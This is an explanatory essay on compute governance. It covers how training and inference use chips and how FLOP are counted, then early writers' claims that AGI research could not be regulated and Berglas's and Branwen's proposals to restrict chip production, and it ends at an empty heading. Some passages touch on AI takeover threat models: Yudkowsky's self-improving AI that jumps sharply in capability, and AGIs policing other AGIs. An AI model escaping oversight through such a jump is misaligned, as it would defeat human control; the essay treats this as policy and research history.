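# How dependence on computing power made AI development something governments could regulate

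## Compute, and what a regulator needs in order to act

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through computing power, or "compute". A government that practises it tracks who holds large amounts of compute, limits who may buy it, or sets conditions on its use. The practice is recent, and few specialists expected it. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) considered whether governments could restrain work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. It concluded that monitoring AGI development would be "next to impossible" once AGI was visibly within reach. By 2026, the European Union had imposed legal duties on developers of AI models based on how much computation had gone into building them, and the United States required licences to export the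 chips that do this computation.

AI development became possible to regulate more because the work itself changed than because governments did. The most capable AI systems had come to depend on very large quantities of specialised hardware. To understand why that matters so much to a regulator, it helps to start with what goes into an AI system.

### The four inputs, and the difference between training and inference

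In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name three technical inputs to AI (algorithms, data and compute) and add the people with the skill to combine them. Algorithms are the instructions that determine a system's design and how it learns. Data is the text, pictures and sound it learns from, including examples labelled by paid workers. Compute means both the chips and the calculations they perform. Skilled people can make a difference even without more data or compute. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind most leading models today, had roughly as much of both as earlier researchers.

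Those leading models are neural networks. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. It takes an input, such as the opening words of a sentence. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds the results, and the last layer produces an output, such as a guess at the next word. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first guesses are worthless. During training, a program compares each guess with the right answer and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better, repeating this for billions or trillions of examples. The resulting skill is stored in the weights rather than written into the code by hand, and a finished model is essentially a file of weights.

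Pre-training, the first stage and the one that uses the most compute, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model, for example by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that such fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Developers have since come to rely more on the later stages, so it is slightly less clear what counts as "a training run". Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

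Inference is the use of a trained model. When a person asks for help planning a trip, chips run the request through the model's weights to produce an itinerary, without changing the weights. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that a few dozen chips may be enough to run a single copy of a large model. Across millions of users, however, inference takes more compute in total than training. Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90% of its machine-learning workload, and Google put it at 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer, need more compute for each reply than earlier models.

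Training a leading model usually happens once, on one large collection of machines, before anyone outside the company has used the model. Inference can happen wherever somebody has the chips and a copy of the weights, including somebody who stole or downloaded them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that regulators in most industries concentrate on the sale and use of products. They argue that this is not enough for the gravest dangers from AI, because officials cannot reliably find every copy of a model once copies are in circulation, and that governments must therefore also regulate how models are developed.

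### Counting the arithmetic

The unit for counting compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding 6.02 and 1.5 or multiplying them, on the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large quantities. Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition* has the same meaning in more formal legal wording. As in scientific notation, the computer stores each number as a whole number of limited length and an exponent that places the point, so 6.02 and 602,000 differ only in the exponent.

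Two quantities go by nearly the same name. The speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second. The size of a training run is a total, in FLOP, with no "per second" about it. They stand to each other as a car's speed stands to the distance on its odometer. Heim and Koessler give a worked case with Nvidia's A100, a chip for data centres, which performs up to 312 trillion FLOP per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running for a week gets through

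312 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Training compute grows in proportion to the number of chips and the time they run. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the expert assessment. A single A100 at full speed would need about 10,000 years for a run of that size, and 53,000 of them would need ten weeks. No chip sustains its rated speed for weeks, so a real run would need more A100s than that, though developers now have faster chips, which reduce the number required.

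An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, which require enormous numbers of near-identical multiplications and additions. Most of these do not have to wait for one another, so a chip that does many at once finishes far sooner than the general-purpose central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer, which works largely through one instruction after another. *AI Chips*, a 2020 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI chips by a trade-off in which they gain speed and efficiency at AI calculations and lose them at others. Designers make further gains by storing numbers at low precision, which neural networks tolerate well, and by speeding up access to memory. The study put the advantage over CPUs at tens to thousands of times. A thousandfold advantage equals 26 years of improvement in general-purpose chips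 at the historical pace, so a developer cannot easily make do with ordinary computers by waiting longer.

Hanna Dohmen of CSET told the Associated Press that there is no completely agreed definition of AI chips. The best-known are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images on screens and still used in home computers for gaming. Sastry and colleagues reserve the term "AI chip" for high-end chips meant for data centres. That narrower definition is more useful for policy because it covers the chips that AI developers buy by the ten thousand and excludes gaming cards. It will need to change if gaming cards become powerful enough to substitute for the restricted chips.

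### What a regulator needs

A rule restrains people only if a regulator can enforce it. The tests that writers on compute governance apply come down to four requirements. The regulator must be able to find the activity, distinguish regulated cases from harmless ones, deny the means to those who break the rule, and do all this before the harm occurs.

A regulator must be able to detect an activity before it can do anything else about it. Sastry and colleagues imagine a law that requires safety measures during the training of frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. A court can penalise a company for ignoring the law only if somebody learns that the company trained such a model. The problem is harder between countries, because no court has authority over them. Arms-control treaties often depend on each party being able to check on the others, because a state that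 expects its rivals to cheat undetected has little reason to restrain itself.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that legislators who want to reduce the risks from AI also have to specify which models are dangerous enough to deserve attention. An ideal measure would track danger closely and take almost no effort to apply, but Heim and Koessler observe that regulators often have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Testing what a model can do is more informative than a simple count, but it takes much more work.

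Regulators in other fields get round this by using a simple measure to decide what to examine closely. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses a risk to wildlife and habitats, it first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant has crossed a set level, and carries out a thorough assessment only if it has. The European Union's Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The number of users is easy to establish and spares officials from studying every small website, although reaching 45 million does not in itself make a platform dangerous. Such a filter will catch some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones, and moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. These errors are tolerable when crossing the threshold brings only a closer look, but much less so when it brings a ban.

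Denying the means can stop people whom punishment doesn't deter. A fine works on people who fear it and whom the authorities can reach. Criminal groups and hostile states may steal a model and have little to fear from the courts of the country they stole it from. To stop them, a regulator needs something it can withhold. Economists call a good excludable if its holder can keep other people from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for the next. A loaf of bread is both, but a tune is neither once people have heard it, so a government would find it hard to take away.

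The last need concerns timing, and here the case for control is more open to dispute. Governments usually rely on penalties after the event. A company that poisons a river pays damages, and the prospect of paying keeps other companies careful. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, think this approach probably suits many harms from AI, especially those that come from inappropriate use. They make an exception for harm so large that no one could compensate for it. A company worth a billion dollars cannot pay for a trillion dollars of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent in the most serious cases. But early intervention restricts people who have not yet hurt anyone, based on a prediction, and Heim and colleagues concede that controls on compute are often a blunt tool for this purpose.

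To act early, regulators also need a measurement that is available early. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, regulators can measure many of the alternatives to FLOP only after a model is in use. The number of users is one example. But a developer can estimate a training run's total FLOP before it starts, by multiplying the planned amount of data by the arithmetic each piece requires, which depends mainly on the model's number of weights. Heim and Koessler point out that companies already make this estimate because they have to reserve chips and secure funding.

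### A recipe and a factory

Suppose a newspaper prints a recipe, and the government later decides the dish is unsafe and bans people from cooking it. People cook in private kitchens with ordinary pans and stoves, and their shopping looks like everyone else's. The newspaper can remove the recipe from its website, but readers already have copies and can easily share them. The authorities learn of a breach only when someone falls ill. For these four reasons, the regulator has no practical way to enforce the ban. The US government faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. People who knew the algorithm could explain it to others.

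A pesticide factory is far easier to regulate. It occupies a site, takes deliveries and uses a great deal of power, and planning officials can know about it before it is built. Inspectors can measure its chimney emissions against a limit. If the owner refuses to comply, the authorities can withhold the permit or shut the factory down, in principle before the first batch leaves the plant. Even so, the factory does not fully pass every test. An inspector who has found the building may still not know what goes on inside it, and an owner with a permit for one product can secretly make another.

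Some activities require both knowledge and physical resources, and a regulator can choose which to control. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts certain chemicals used to make chemical weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. Governments control access to nuclear materials for similar reasons. Controlling materials doesn't work when everything needed is already widely available. But when an activity requires a material that few suppliers can make, the regulator can monitor that material and let the knowledge circulate.

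## Why early writers on AI risk thought AGI research could not be regulated

Until about 2016, most people who wrote about the dangers of AGI thought of it as a recipe. The hard part, in their view, was working out how intelligence works. Whoever managed that could write the answer down as code and run it on computers that anyone could buy. These writers seldom argued at length that governments could not regulate such work. Most dealt with the question in a page or two on the way to recommending something else, so a reader has to assemble the full argument from several authors. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt were developing OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at AGI. John McGinnis was a law professor at Northwestern University, James Miller an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.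 Between them they supply five premises:

1. AGI needs little physical infrastructure. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, wrote that AI research "can be done in a garage".
2. People can therefore build it in secret. Miller made this point in *Singularity Rising* (2012), as Sotala and Yampolskiy report in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), their survey of the field.
3. No test separates dangerous research from ordinary software. Goertzel and Pitt could find no rule clear enough to write into government policy.
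4. Adequate computers are already everywhere. Yudkowsky wrote this in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).
5. Any nation that abstains loses to those that do not. Goertzel and Pitt expected other countries to speed up if one country slowed down.

If all five are true, a regulator cannot find AGI research, tell it apart from harmless work, or withhold anything the researchers need. Governments also have little reason to try, because each expects its rivals to continue.

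### Why AGI looked cheap

McGinnis argued that AI research would be harder to prohibit than nuclear weapons. A bomb draws on relatively few technologies, and building one takes more money and equipment than almost any group except a state can assemble. AI research was being done at institutions no richer than colleges. It could also succeed by many routes, some of them not yet discovered, so an inspector would be unsure what to look for. McGinnis cites a source for what a bomb requires but none for what AGI would require, because none existed. The low cost of research on intelligence in 2010 was weak evidence about the cost of a finished system. He wrote that prohibitions would fail "at least under current technology", which leaves open the possibility that they could work later.

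Yudkowsky had his own reasons for expecting AGI to require few resources. In a blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he argued that a well-designed mind would do more than a human mind with less data and fewer computing operations, so a small group of programmers could teach it. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he compared humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large and have six times as much prefrontal cortex, the region most closely associated with planning. That difference in hardware is modest compared with the enormous difference in what the two species can do, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that software matters more.

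The comparison concerns what a finished mind needs to run, and is much weaker evidence of what it takes to find the design. Natural selection found the human design, as Yudkowsky pointed out, through a vast amount of brute computation and no understanding. He suggested more generally that people should think of AI as requiring a minimum level of understanding, which falls as hardware improves, rather than a minimum amount of hardware. The better a researcher understands intelligence, the less computing power they need.

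So his position never ruled out reaching AGI through computing power alone. He thought that route was more dangerous because it would let people build an AI without knowing why it worked. He imagined a team that shows off a promising prototype, raises another $100 million and buys a thousand times as much supercomputing power. He doubted that this would increase intelligence anything like a thousandfold, but added that mere doubt was unreliable when nobody could do the calculation. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) were more definite in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem requiring new insight, and reported that most of the AI field also saw software as the bottleneck.

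Computing figures from the time seemed to support these writers' view. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the human brain's capacity at 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated it at around 10¹⁷. In November 2012 the world's fastest supercomputer reached 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and the five-hundredth fastest reached 10¹³. Operations and FLOP do not convert exactly, but very roughly the fastest machine matched a hundred brains on Moravec's estimate and a tenth of a brain on Bostrom's. No program came close to the brain's general ability to learn, so the missing piece appeared to be the program.

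The claim that adequate computers were everywhere required a further assumption. Even the five-hundredth fastest supercomputer fell short of the lower estimate by a factor of ten, and a desktop computer fell much further short. A writer had to assume either that AGI would run far more efficiently than a brain, as Yudkowsky did, or that chips would soon catch up, as McGinnis did. McGinnis relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. He expected computers to match the brain's capacity between 2025 and 2030, or by the middle of the century if that pace slowed.

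In Bostrom and Cirkovic's edited volume, Yudkowsky compared computer chips to the materials used in nuclear weapons. Governments fight the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, but computer chips were already in people's wristwatches, phones and dishwashers. He asked readers to imagine that cars and ships all over the world had been running on small amounts of enriched uranium before any physicist thought of the chain reaction. In that world, the public would have lacked only the idea needed to build a bomb, and there would have been no large, visible installations, such as enrichment centrifuges, to give warning. He therefore would not have relied on controls over supercomputers to prevent AGI.

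He held to this view in 2016. In an interview for *Scientific American*, Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, asked him what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky replied that, short of magical powers or an unshakeable regime, he could see no reasonable law that would delay AI for very long on a planet where computers were already ubiquitous. (He later looked to hardware for a point of control. If Anyone Builds It's *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a companion to a book he co-wrote, holds that governments would have to make sure nobody used AI chips to develop more capable AI.)

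Politics may have made such conclusions easier to accept. *Is effective regulation of AI possible?*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), attributes the lack of debate about regulation partly to a libertarian streak among leading AI thinkers and developers. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he was not an absolute libertarian, though much of what he proposed to do as a hypothetical king was to remove rules on employment and housing. But even with the unlimited political power that Horgan's question gave him, he expected the law to fail, citing the number of computers in the world.

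If AGI research was cheap, it would also be easy to hide. Goertzel and Pitt observed that developing and testing nuclear weapons tends to have large physical effects, which other countries can detect from a distance. A state that broke a ban on AGI would produce no such signal. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, Miller argued that although avoiding a race would be in every nation's interest, most would probably sign a treaty and break it, because each could run a secret programme without much risk of discovery.

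The claims about infrastructure, secrecy and ordinary computers all assume that AGI was held back by a missing insight. If AGI instead required machines that only a few organisations could afford, a government could look for those machines, and ordinary devices such as phones and dishwashers would not be enough to build it.

### Definitions and rivals

Even if AGI needed a computer the size of a power station, a regulator would still have to say which research was dangerous. Researchers distinguish AGI from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Goertzel and Pitt accepted this distinction but could not turn it into a test. They asked at what level of intelligence a government would ban a search engine that answers in ordinary language, a call-centre chatbot or a robot that cleans houses.

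They had some evidence that the problem was hard. About a dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop, largely to devise tests of this kind, but had reached no definite conclusion and instead recommended a looser approach that combined several evaluations from different scenarios. An earlier workshop, funded by the US Naval Research Office, had achieved even less. OpenCog itself was hard to classify, because its developers were aiming at AGI but could also use its learning modules as narrow AI.

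Goertzel and Pitt thought enforcement would be difficult even with an agreed definition. If a government banned AI-based trading and allowed only linear regression, an older and simpler statistical method, someone would have to stop hedge fund programmers from secretly replacing it with better code. They found it just as hard to imagine the US government forcing Google and Bing back to the search technology of 1997 because language processing is a step towards AGI. They knew that governments had slowed down one valuable technology, nuclear power, but it belonged to a single sector and had relatively modest economic benefits. It was also clear what the rules covered, and the risks were immediate.

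This is a strong objection to any rule that depends on how general a program's intelligence is, or on what its developers hope it will become, but a weaker objection to a rule that depends on something easier to observe. The experts at the workshops were trying to measure intelligence itself. Regulators in other fields often manage with a cruder sign of danger, such as the concentration of a contaminant, but Goertzel and Pitt did not look for one.

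Some early writers also saw rivalry between states as a barrier to regulation, however AGI was built. McGinnis thought that if the United States gave up the technology, what he called rogue nations would only have more incentive to develop it. He already saw the military value of computing, as American forces had gone from ten Predator drones in use in 2001 to 180 by the end of 2007. He argued that a global agreement would run into the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament, citing Iran and North Korea as recent examples. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Miller suggested that a nation losing the race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike, even if retaliation would kill most of its own population. He saw the same pressure among companies, where each developer reasons that if it refuses to take a risk, somebody else will take it first.

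People continued to give reasons that did not depend on AGI being buildable in a garage. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* later collected arguments against trying to slow AI, including that the effort would gain only a few years and that nobody could persuade enough people to cooperate.

Fear of rivals makes a treaty harder to reach, but it also makes one worth having if states can check that others aren't secretly breaking it. McGinnis thought international institutions could not verify even a ban on producing nuclear weapons, which would be easier to check. Sotala and Yampolskiy took the difficulties seriously but replied that many technologies had been successfully regulated internationally.

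### Too early, then too late

Goertzel and Pitt also expected a government ban on AGI research to fail whether it was attempted before or after an "AGI Sputnik". This was their term for a technical achievement that would make it obvious to the public and to politicians that useful, human-level AGI was only a short or moderate time away. The name comes from the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the American public into taking the space race seriously.

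Before a breakthrough in AGI, the case for a ban would rest on speculation, while narrow AI was already making money and improving people's lives. A government would have to give up those benefits to prevent a danger that few people believed in. After a breakthrough, people would believe in AGI, but also in its benefits. Technology would be advancing faster than diplomacy, and some nations would press ahead while diplomats were still negotiating. Goertzel and Pitt thought a failed ban could be worse than none, because law-abiding countries would stop while others continued. That might delay AGI somewhat, but it would make it less likely that the first people to build it cared about ethics.

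They thought governments might have time to set up treaties like those on nuclear weapons only if the Sputnik moment turned out to be largely an illusion, because severe technical bottlenecks lay between it and full AGI. They did not say what the bottlenecks might be, but a shortage of suitable hardware would be one.

Yudkowsky gave a separate reason to expect little warning. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he compared an AI that improves itself with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes, on average, slightly less than one more, the reaction dies away. Fermi's team built up the reactor slowly, and for a long time nothing dramatic happened. When they withdrew the last control rod, the average rose to 1.0006 and the neutron intensity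 began to double every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought that if each improvement an AI made to itself led, on average, to more than one further improvement, its abilities could increase sharply after years of unremarkable progress.

If AI could make such a jump, regulators could not treat the absence of alarming systems as evidence of safety. The analogy shows only that the jump is conceivable. Whether AI has such a threshold depends on facts about algorithms that nobody knew. Yudkowsky acknowledged to Horgan that there was no graph of progress towards the threshold and no way to tell whether it was near or far.

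### What to do instead

Yudkowsky compared plans for dealing with AGI by how many people each one needed. Halting a dangerous technology altogether requires nearly everyone to cooperate, because a single holdout can finish the work, and he thought such cooperation was impossible. Changing the law requires a majority, decades of effort and some luck. A small group with enough money can carry out a local plan by itself. Raising $100 million is hard, he observed, but much easier than bringing about global political change.

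Yudkowsky thought legislation could be useful if no single AI could do catastrophic damage. It would then be enough for most AIs to be safe, and a law might achieve that by making researchers publish their safety plans or by penalising those whose systems caused harm. But he thought it more likely that the first AI to pass the threshold of self-improvement would determine the outcome for everybody, so that AI had to be safe. He called such a system "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose benevolent motives stay in place as it rewrites itself.

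This became the Singularity Institute's main strategy. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave two reasons for it: a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce, and well-designed AI could bring enormous benefits. Their research programme still covered some political questions, including methods of international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win. In his interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky imagined a "Manhattan Project on an island", where researchers on hedge-fund salaries could work on parts of the AGI problem without publishing results that brought everyone else closer to building it. He expected that even this project would be racing against an unknown deadline.

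Goertzel and Pitt preferred to develop AGI in the open rather than in secret, so that more people could find the flaws. They distrusted elite groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, and pointed out that outsiders can seize such a group's work and that members can defect with it. They also wanted AGI developed soon, before the available technology became so powerful that people with little interest in ethics could build it by brute force.

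McGinnis thought the government should pay for safety research. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed a different approach in 2000, which was to relinquish the technologies leading to strong AI (McGinnis's term for what others call AGI). Joy hoped scientists would swear an oath, like the one doctors take, to avoid such work. McGinnis replied that many would refuse because they did not share Joy's fears, and that governments and private industry would tempt or press the others to break their word. Even a scientist who meant to keep the oath might be unable to, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI.

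He suggested grants like those of the US National Institutes of Health, with panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists choosing projects that would both advance AI and make it safer. The government could not easily offer a prize instead, because officials did not know enough about what a friendly AI project must do to define success clearly. Congress could start small and expand the programme if it worked. He hoped that safe systems with a head start would eventually help guard against dangerous ones. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a LessWrong wiki page by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, describes a similar proposal that Kaushal and Nolan made in 2015. Kaushal and Nolan argued that rules on AGI development would give a speed advantage to any project willing to evade them, so the government should fund projects that met its criteria, possibly on the scale of a new Manhattan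 Project.

All these plans depend on careful developers finishing before careless ones despite doing extra work on safety, and none explains very well why they would. Money helps, but a rival with as much money and fewer scruples would still have the advantage.

If AGI projects could be kept secret, the remaining option was to watch everybody. Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute, noted that narrow AI or early AGI could search the results of wiretapping and mass surveillance for signs of forbidden projects. Goertzel discussed an "AGI Nanny" and a network of AGIs that would police other AGIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who describe these ideas, considered large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and doubted that voters would accept it solely to reduce AGI risk. But they thought regulators might be able to use surveillance that governments had introduced for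 other reasons.

### The case for regulating anyway

A minority of writers still wanted regulation, and Sotala and Yampolskiy report several of their proposals. James Hughes, a sociologist, thought governments should regulate AGI as they had regulated earlier technologies, through state agencies and international cooperation. Richard Posner, a US federal judge, wanted a law requiring a federal board to review research projects in dangerous fields for catastrophic risks. The board could forbid a project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had proposed that universities review AGI research as they already review medical and social research on people. Their review boards could supervise a project, limit its funding or ban it completely, and would encourage research on safety.

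Boards like these work only if researchers submit their plans. They suit universities, where scientists need approval and grants, but would do little about a private group that never applied. Posner's law would at least make such a group's work illegal, though someone would still have to discover it.

Wilson's proposal was possibly the most detailed that Sotala and Yampolskiy found. He recommended an international treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether AGI, or another line of research, had reached a "reasonable level of concern". Once it had, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. The treaty would also create ethical oversight organisations for researchers, a system for monitoring abuses of dangerous technologies, and some oversight of scientific publications. This partly answers the Sputnik argument, because governments would agree on the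 procedure before the alarming event instead of negotiating after it. But the experts would still have to define the dangerous research, and monitoring it would still require something that could be observed.

Shulman suggested that machine intelligences could verify compliance with a treaty. A government might hesitate to admit foreign officials to its laboratories, since they could carry military secrets home, but it could admit a machine that was able to report violations and nothing else. However, both sides would need to trust an advanced AI before they had agreed on how to control advanced AI. Shulman also argued that world leaders might cooperate over AGI more than they usually do, because it would upset the balance of power more than any earlier technology. Those stakes could just as well push leaders into conflict, as Miller's first-strike scenario suggests.

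None of these proposals disputed that AGI would be cheap to develop. Sotala and Yampolskiy came closest when discussing how much surveillance a ban would require. They acknowledged that McGinnis and Miller thought AGI much easier to hide than nuclear weapons, but noted in half a sentence, without figures, that cutting-edge research in high technology tends to need major investments, which fairly ordinary surveillance might detect. Both this and the idea that AGI could be built in a garage were guesses, the first about how advanced technology gets built and the second about how little money an insight requires. In 2015 neither side had an AGI project whose costs it could measure.

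In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer used a heading that describes AI research and development as "Discreet, Diffuse, Discrete, and Opaque", which is close to what McGinnis had believed. But according to Kaj_Sotala and colleagues, Scherer also argued that AI might be open to regulation because governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in developing it. Such organisations are easy to locate and have a lot to lose in court.

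Sotala and Yampolskiy ultimately favoured regulation, though they could not say which kind would work best. They thought an AGI arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes and worth trying to prevent, even if the attempt might well fail. They also warned that rules would achieve little if developers saw them as a nuisance and thought the danger was overblown, so advocates of regulation would have to persuade developers as well as governments.

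## Early proposals to restrict computer hardware, and why they were rejected

Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulating AGI research but rejected the more drastic idea of restricting the computers that AGI would run on. Their 33-page survey gives the idea one paragraph, which cites Anthony Berglas and Gwern Branwen. Both had noticed that advanced chips are much harder to make than software, and both compared chips to the materials for nuclear weapons.

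### Starving AI of computing power

*Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (Berglas 2008, revised 2012) made the blunter proposal that governments ban the production of faster computers. Berglas agreed with most other early writers that governments could not contain the knowledge. Once the field came close to AGI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish the work. But he argued that they would need modern processors, which nobody could make in the kind of garage where McGinnis thought people could do AI research. Making them takes ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and large teams of specialists.

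Berglas used nuclear fuel as his precedent. He wrote that anyone with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium can make a bomb fairly easily, but that producing the material is much harder, and governments control it reasonably well. He argued that people would reject even a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium rather than have plutonium scattered throughout society. Yudkowsky had used a similar comparison to argue the opposite. The comparison supports Berglas's argument only if the dangerous material, in this case computer hardware, is still scarce.

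Berglas thought that supercomputers, or large networks of hijacked home computers, might not be far from matching a human brain. Ordinary computers could by then understand speech almost as well as people, and he judged that the brain areas responsible for this take up well over 0.01% of the brain. On that crude basis, a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop would probably match a whole brain. He therefore said that governments should ideally weaken new processors and destroy existing ones. He suggested a processor speed of 10 megahertz and one megabyte of memory, roughly a desktop computer of 1990. Such a machine would be a thousand times weaker than those on sale when he wrote, but he thought it could run nearly all the most useful programs, with the possible exception of games with elaborate graphics.

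He also accepted that hardware rarely held AI research back, because the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the software. He suspected the software might be short. By his rough calculation, the genetic difference that makes humans more intelligent than chimpanzees could be as little as 0.01 megabytes of data, which suggested to him that a few clever insights might suddenly solve AI. This weakens his proposal, since limiting chips does little if a short program can run on existing ones. But he aimed only to gain time, perhaps a few decades or centuries, for researchers to look for a safe design.

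### From brain emulation to chip factories

Branwen reached the idea independently and developed it in more detail in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), which examines whether governments could slow progress in chips. He declined to argue that they should. He noted that slower economic growth causes deaths, and that anyone who wanted to slow it deliberately would need a far stronger case than he could make.

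His argument starts with brain emulation, copying a human brain into software in enough detail that the copy thinks like the original. Some writers considered emulated people untrustworthy and a possible threat to human survival. Estimates of the computing speed needed ranged from 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, if a fairly simple model of the brain's networks is enough, to 10⁴³, if the program must simulate individual molecules. He used projections in which supercomputers would reach the lower speed in 2019 and the higher one in 2111. AGI designed from scratch might need as much computing power as an emulation, or far less if researchers found efficient methods that evolution had not produced.

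Slower progress in hardware would therefore make brain emulation less likely to arrive before designed AGI. Slower progress in software would do the opposite.

Hardware progress in turn depended on a few very expensive factories, known as fabs. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was preparing to build one for more than $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and the number fell as the technology advanced. Twenty companies could make chips of an older generation, with features 130 nanometres wide, but only five could make the newest ones. Branwen anticipated the objection that regulation would simply push production into many small fabs. He replied that fabs had grown so large because size made chips much cheaper, so chips from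 small fabs would be more expensive and improve more slowly, and the regulator's aim was to slow progress.

Branwen also collected examples of how easily the hardware supply could be disrupted. In December 2010 a voltage dip interrupted power at a Toshiba memory-chip plant for about 0.07 seconds, and world output of that kind of memory fell by an estimated 7.5%. In 2011 floods hit the part of Thailand that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Branwen estimated that this set back the long decline in hard-drive prices by two years.

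He thought only states could exploit this weakness, because terrorists lacked the means and discipline, and companies could easily protect a fab against them. Governments could withdraw research subsidies, impose rules or punish companies that ignored them. An illegal fab would be hard to hide because it needs special construction, a great deal of water and up to about 60 megawatts of electricity. All the leading fabs also appeared to be in countries allied with the United States. He did not expect any government to bomb a fab to delay AGI, because the United States had declined to attack the Soviet nuclear programme when it had much better reasons.

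The history of nuclear weapons also made him somewhat optimistic. Early in the nuclear age, people generally expected the bomb to keep spreading to more countries, but 67 years after Hiroshima he counted only eight nuclear powers, and the newer ones had fairly crude weapons. Defying a limit on chips would be harder than copying an old bomb design, because a country would have to keep advancing the most complicated manufacturing technology in the world without outside suppliers.

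Readers who discussed the essay online raised several objections. One argued that the nuclear comparison fails politically. The non-proliferation treaty served the interests of the five existing nuclear powers because it let them keep their weapons and kept others out, while a halt to chip progress would require the leading producers to give up something valuable. Branwen answered that experts had been wrong about the spread of nuclear weapons, and that China would need decades to catch up in chips. But his own essay supports the objection, because he thought China was very unlikely to join such an agreement. He wrote that its government's chief task was economic growth and that it regarded international agreements as tools of a system stacked against it.

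Another reader questioned whether the accidents were good evidence, arguing that a flood may bankrupt one company, but investors will pay for a new factory as long as they expect it to be profitable, so only repeated disruption would do lasting damage. Hard-drive prices stayed high for longer than this reader expected, but Branwen later acknowledged that mergers among manufacturers might also have contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the floods. Others pointed out that better computers help with other dangers, including epidemics, or that the rising cost of fabs might end Moore's law without any regulation.

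### Why the survey dismissed the idea

Sotala and Yampolskiy classed both proposals as relinquishment, their term for plans to abandon the technologies that could lead to AGI. They did not consider relinquishment viable and thought it had the same problems as regulation, only worse. No society had permanently given up a general technology with so many uses, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect this to change.

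Advocates of relinquishment often pointed out that China abandoned its great sea voyages in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. Branwen cited both examples to show that political will can reverse even dramatic technical progress. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy replied to another writer who had used the same examples that China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. Both points are fair, but Sotala and Yampolskiy were considering whether a society could give up a technology permanently, while Berglas and Branwen were only asking how to delay one. A restriction that lasted for decades would not be permanent, but it would still achieve the delay Berglas and Branwen had in mind.

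According to a footnote in the survey, Berglas had said privately that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. The footnote does not give his reasons, so it adds little to the case against his proposal. But by the end of 2014, the most outspoken advocate of hardware limits had given up on them.

### What a limit on chips would have stopped

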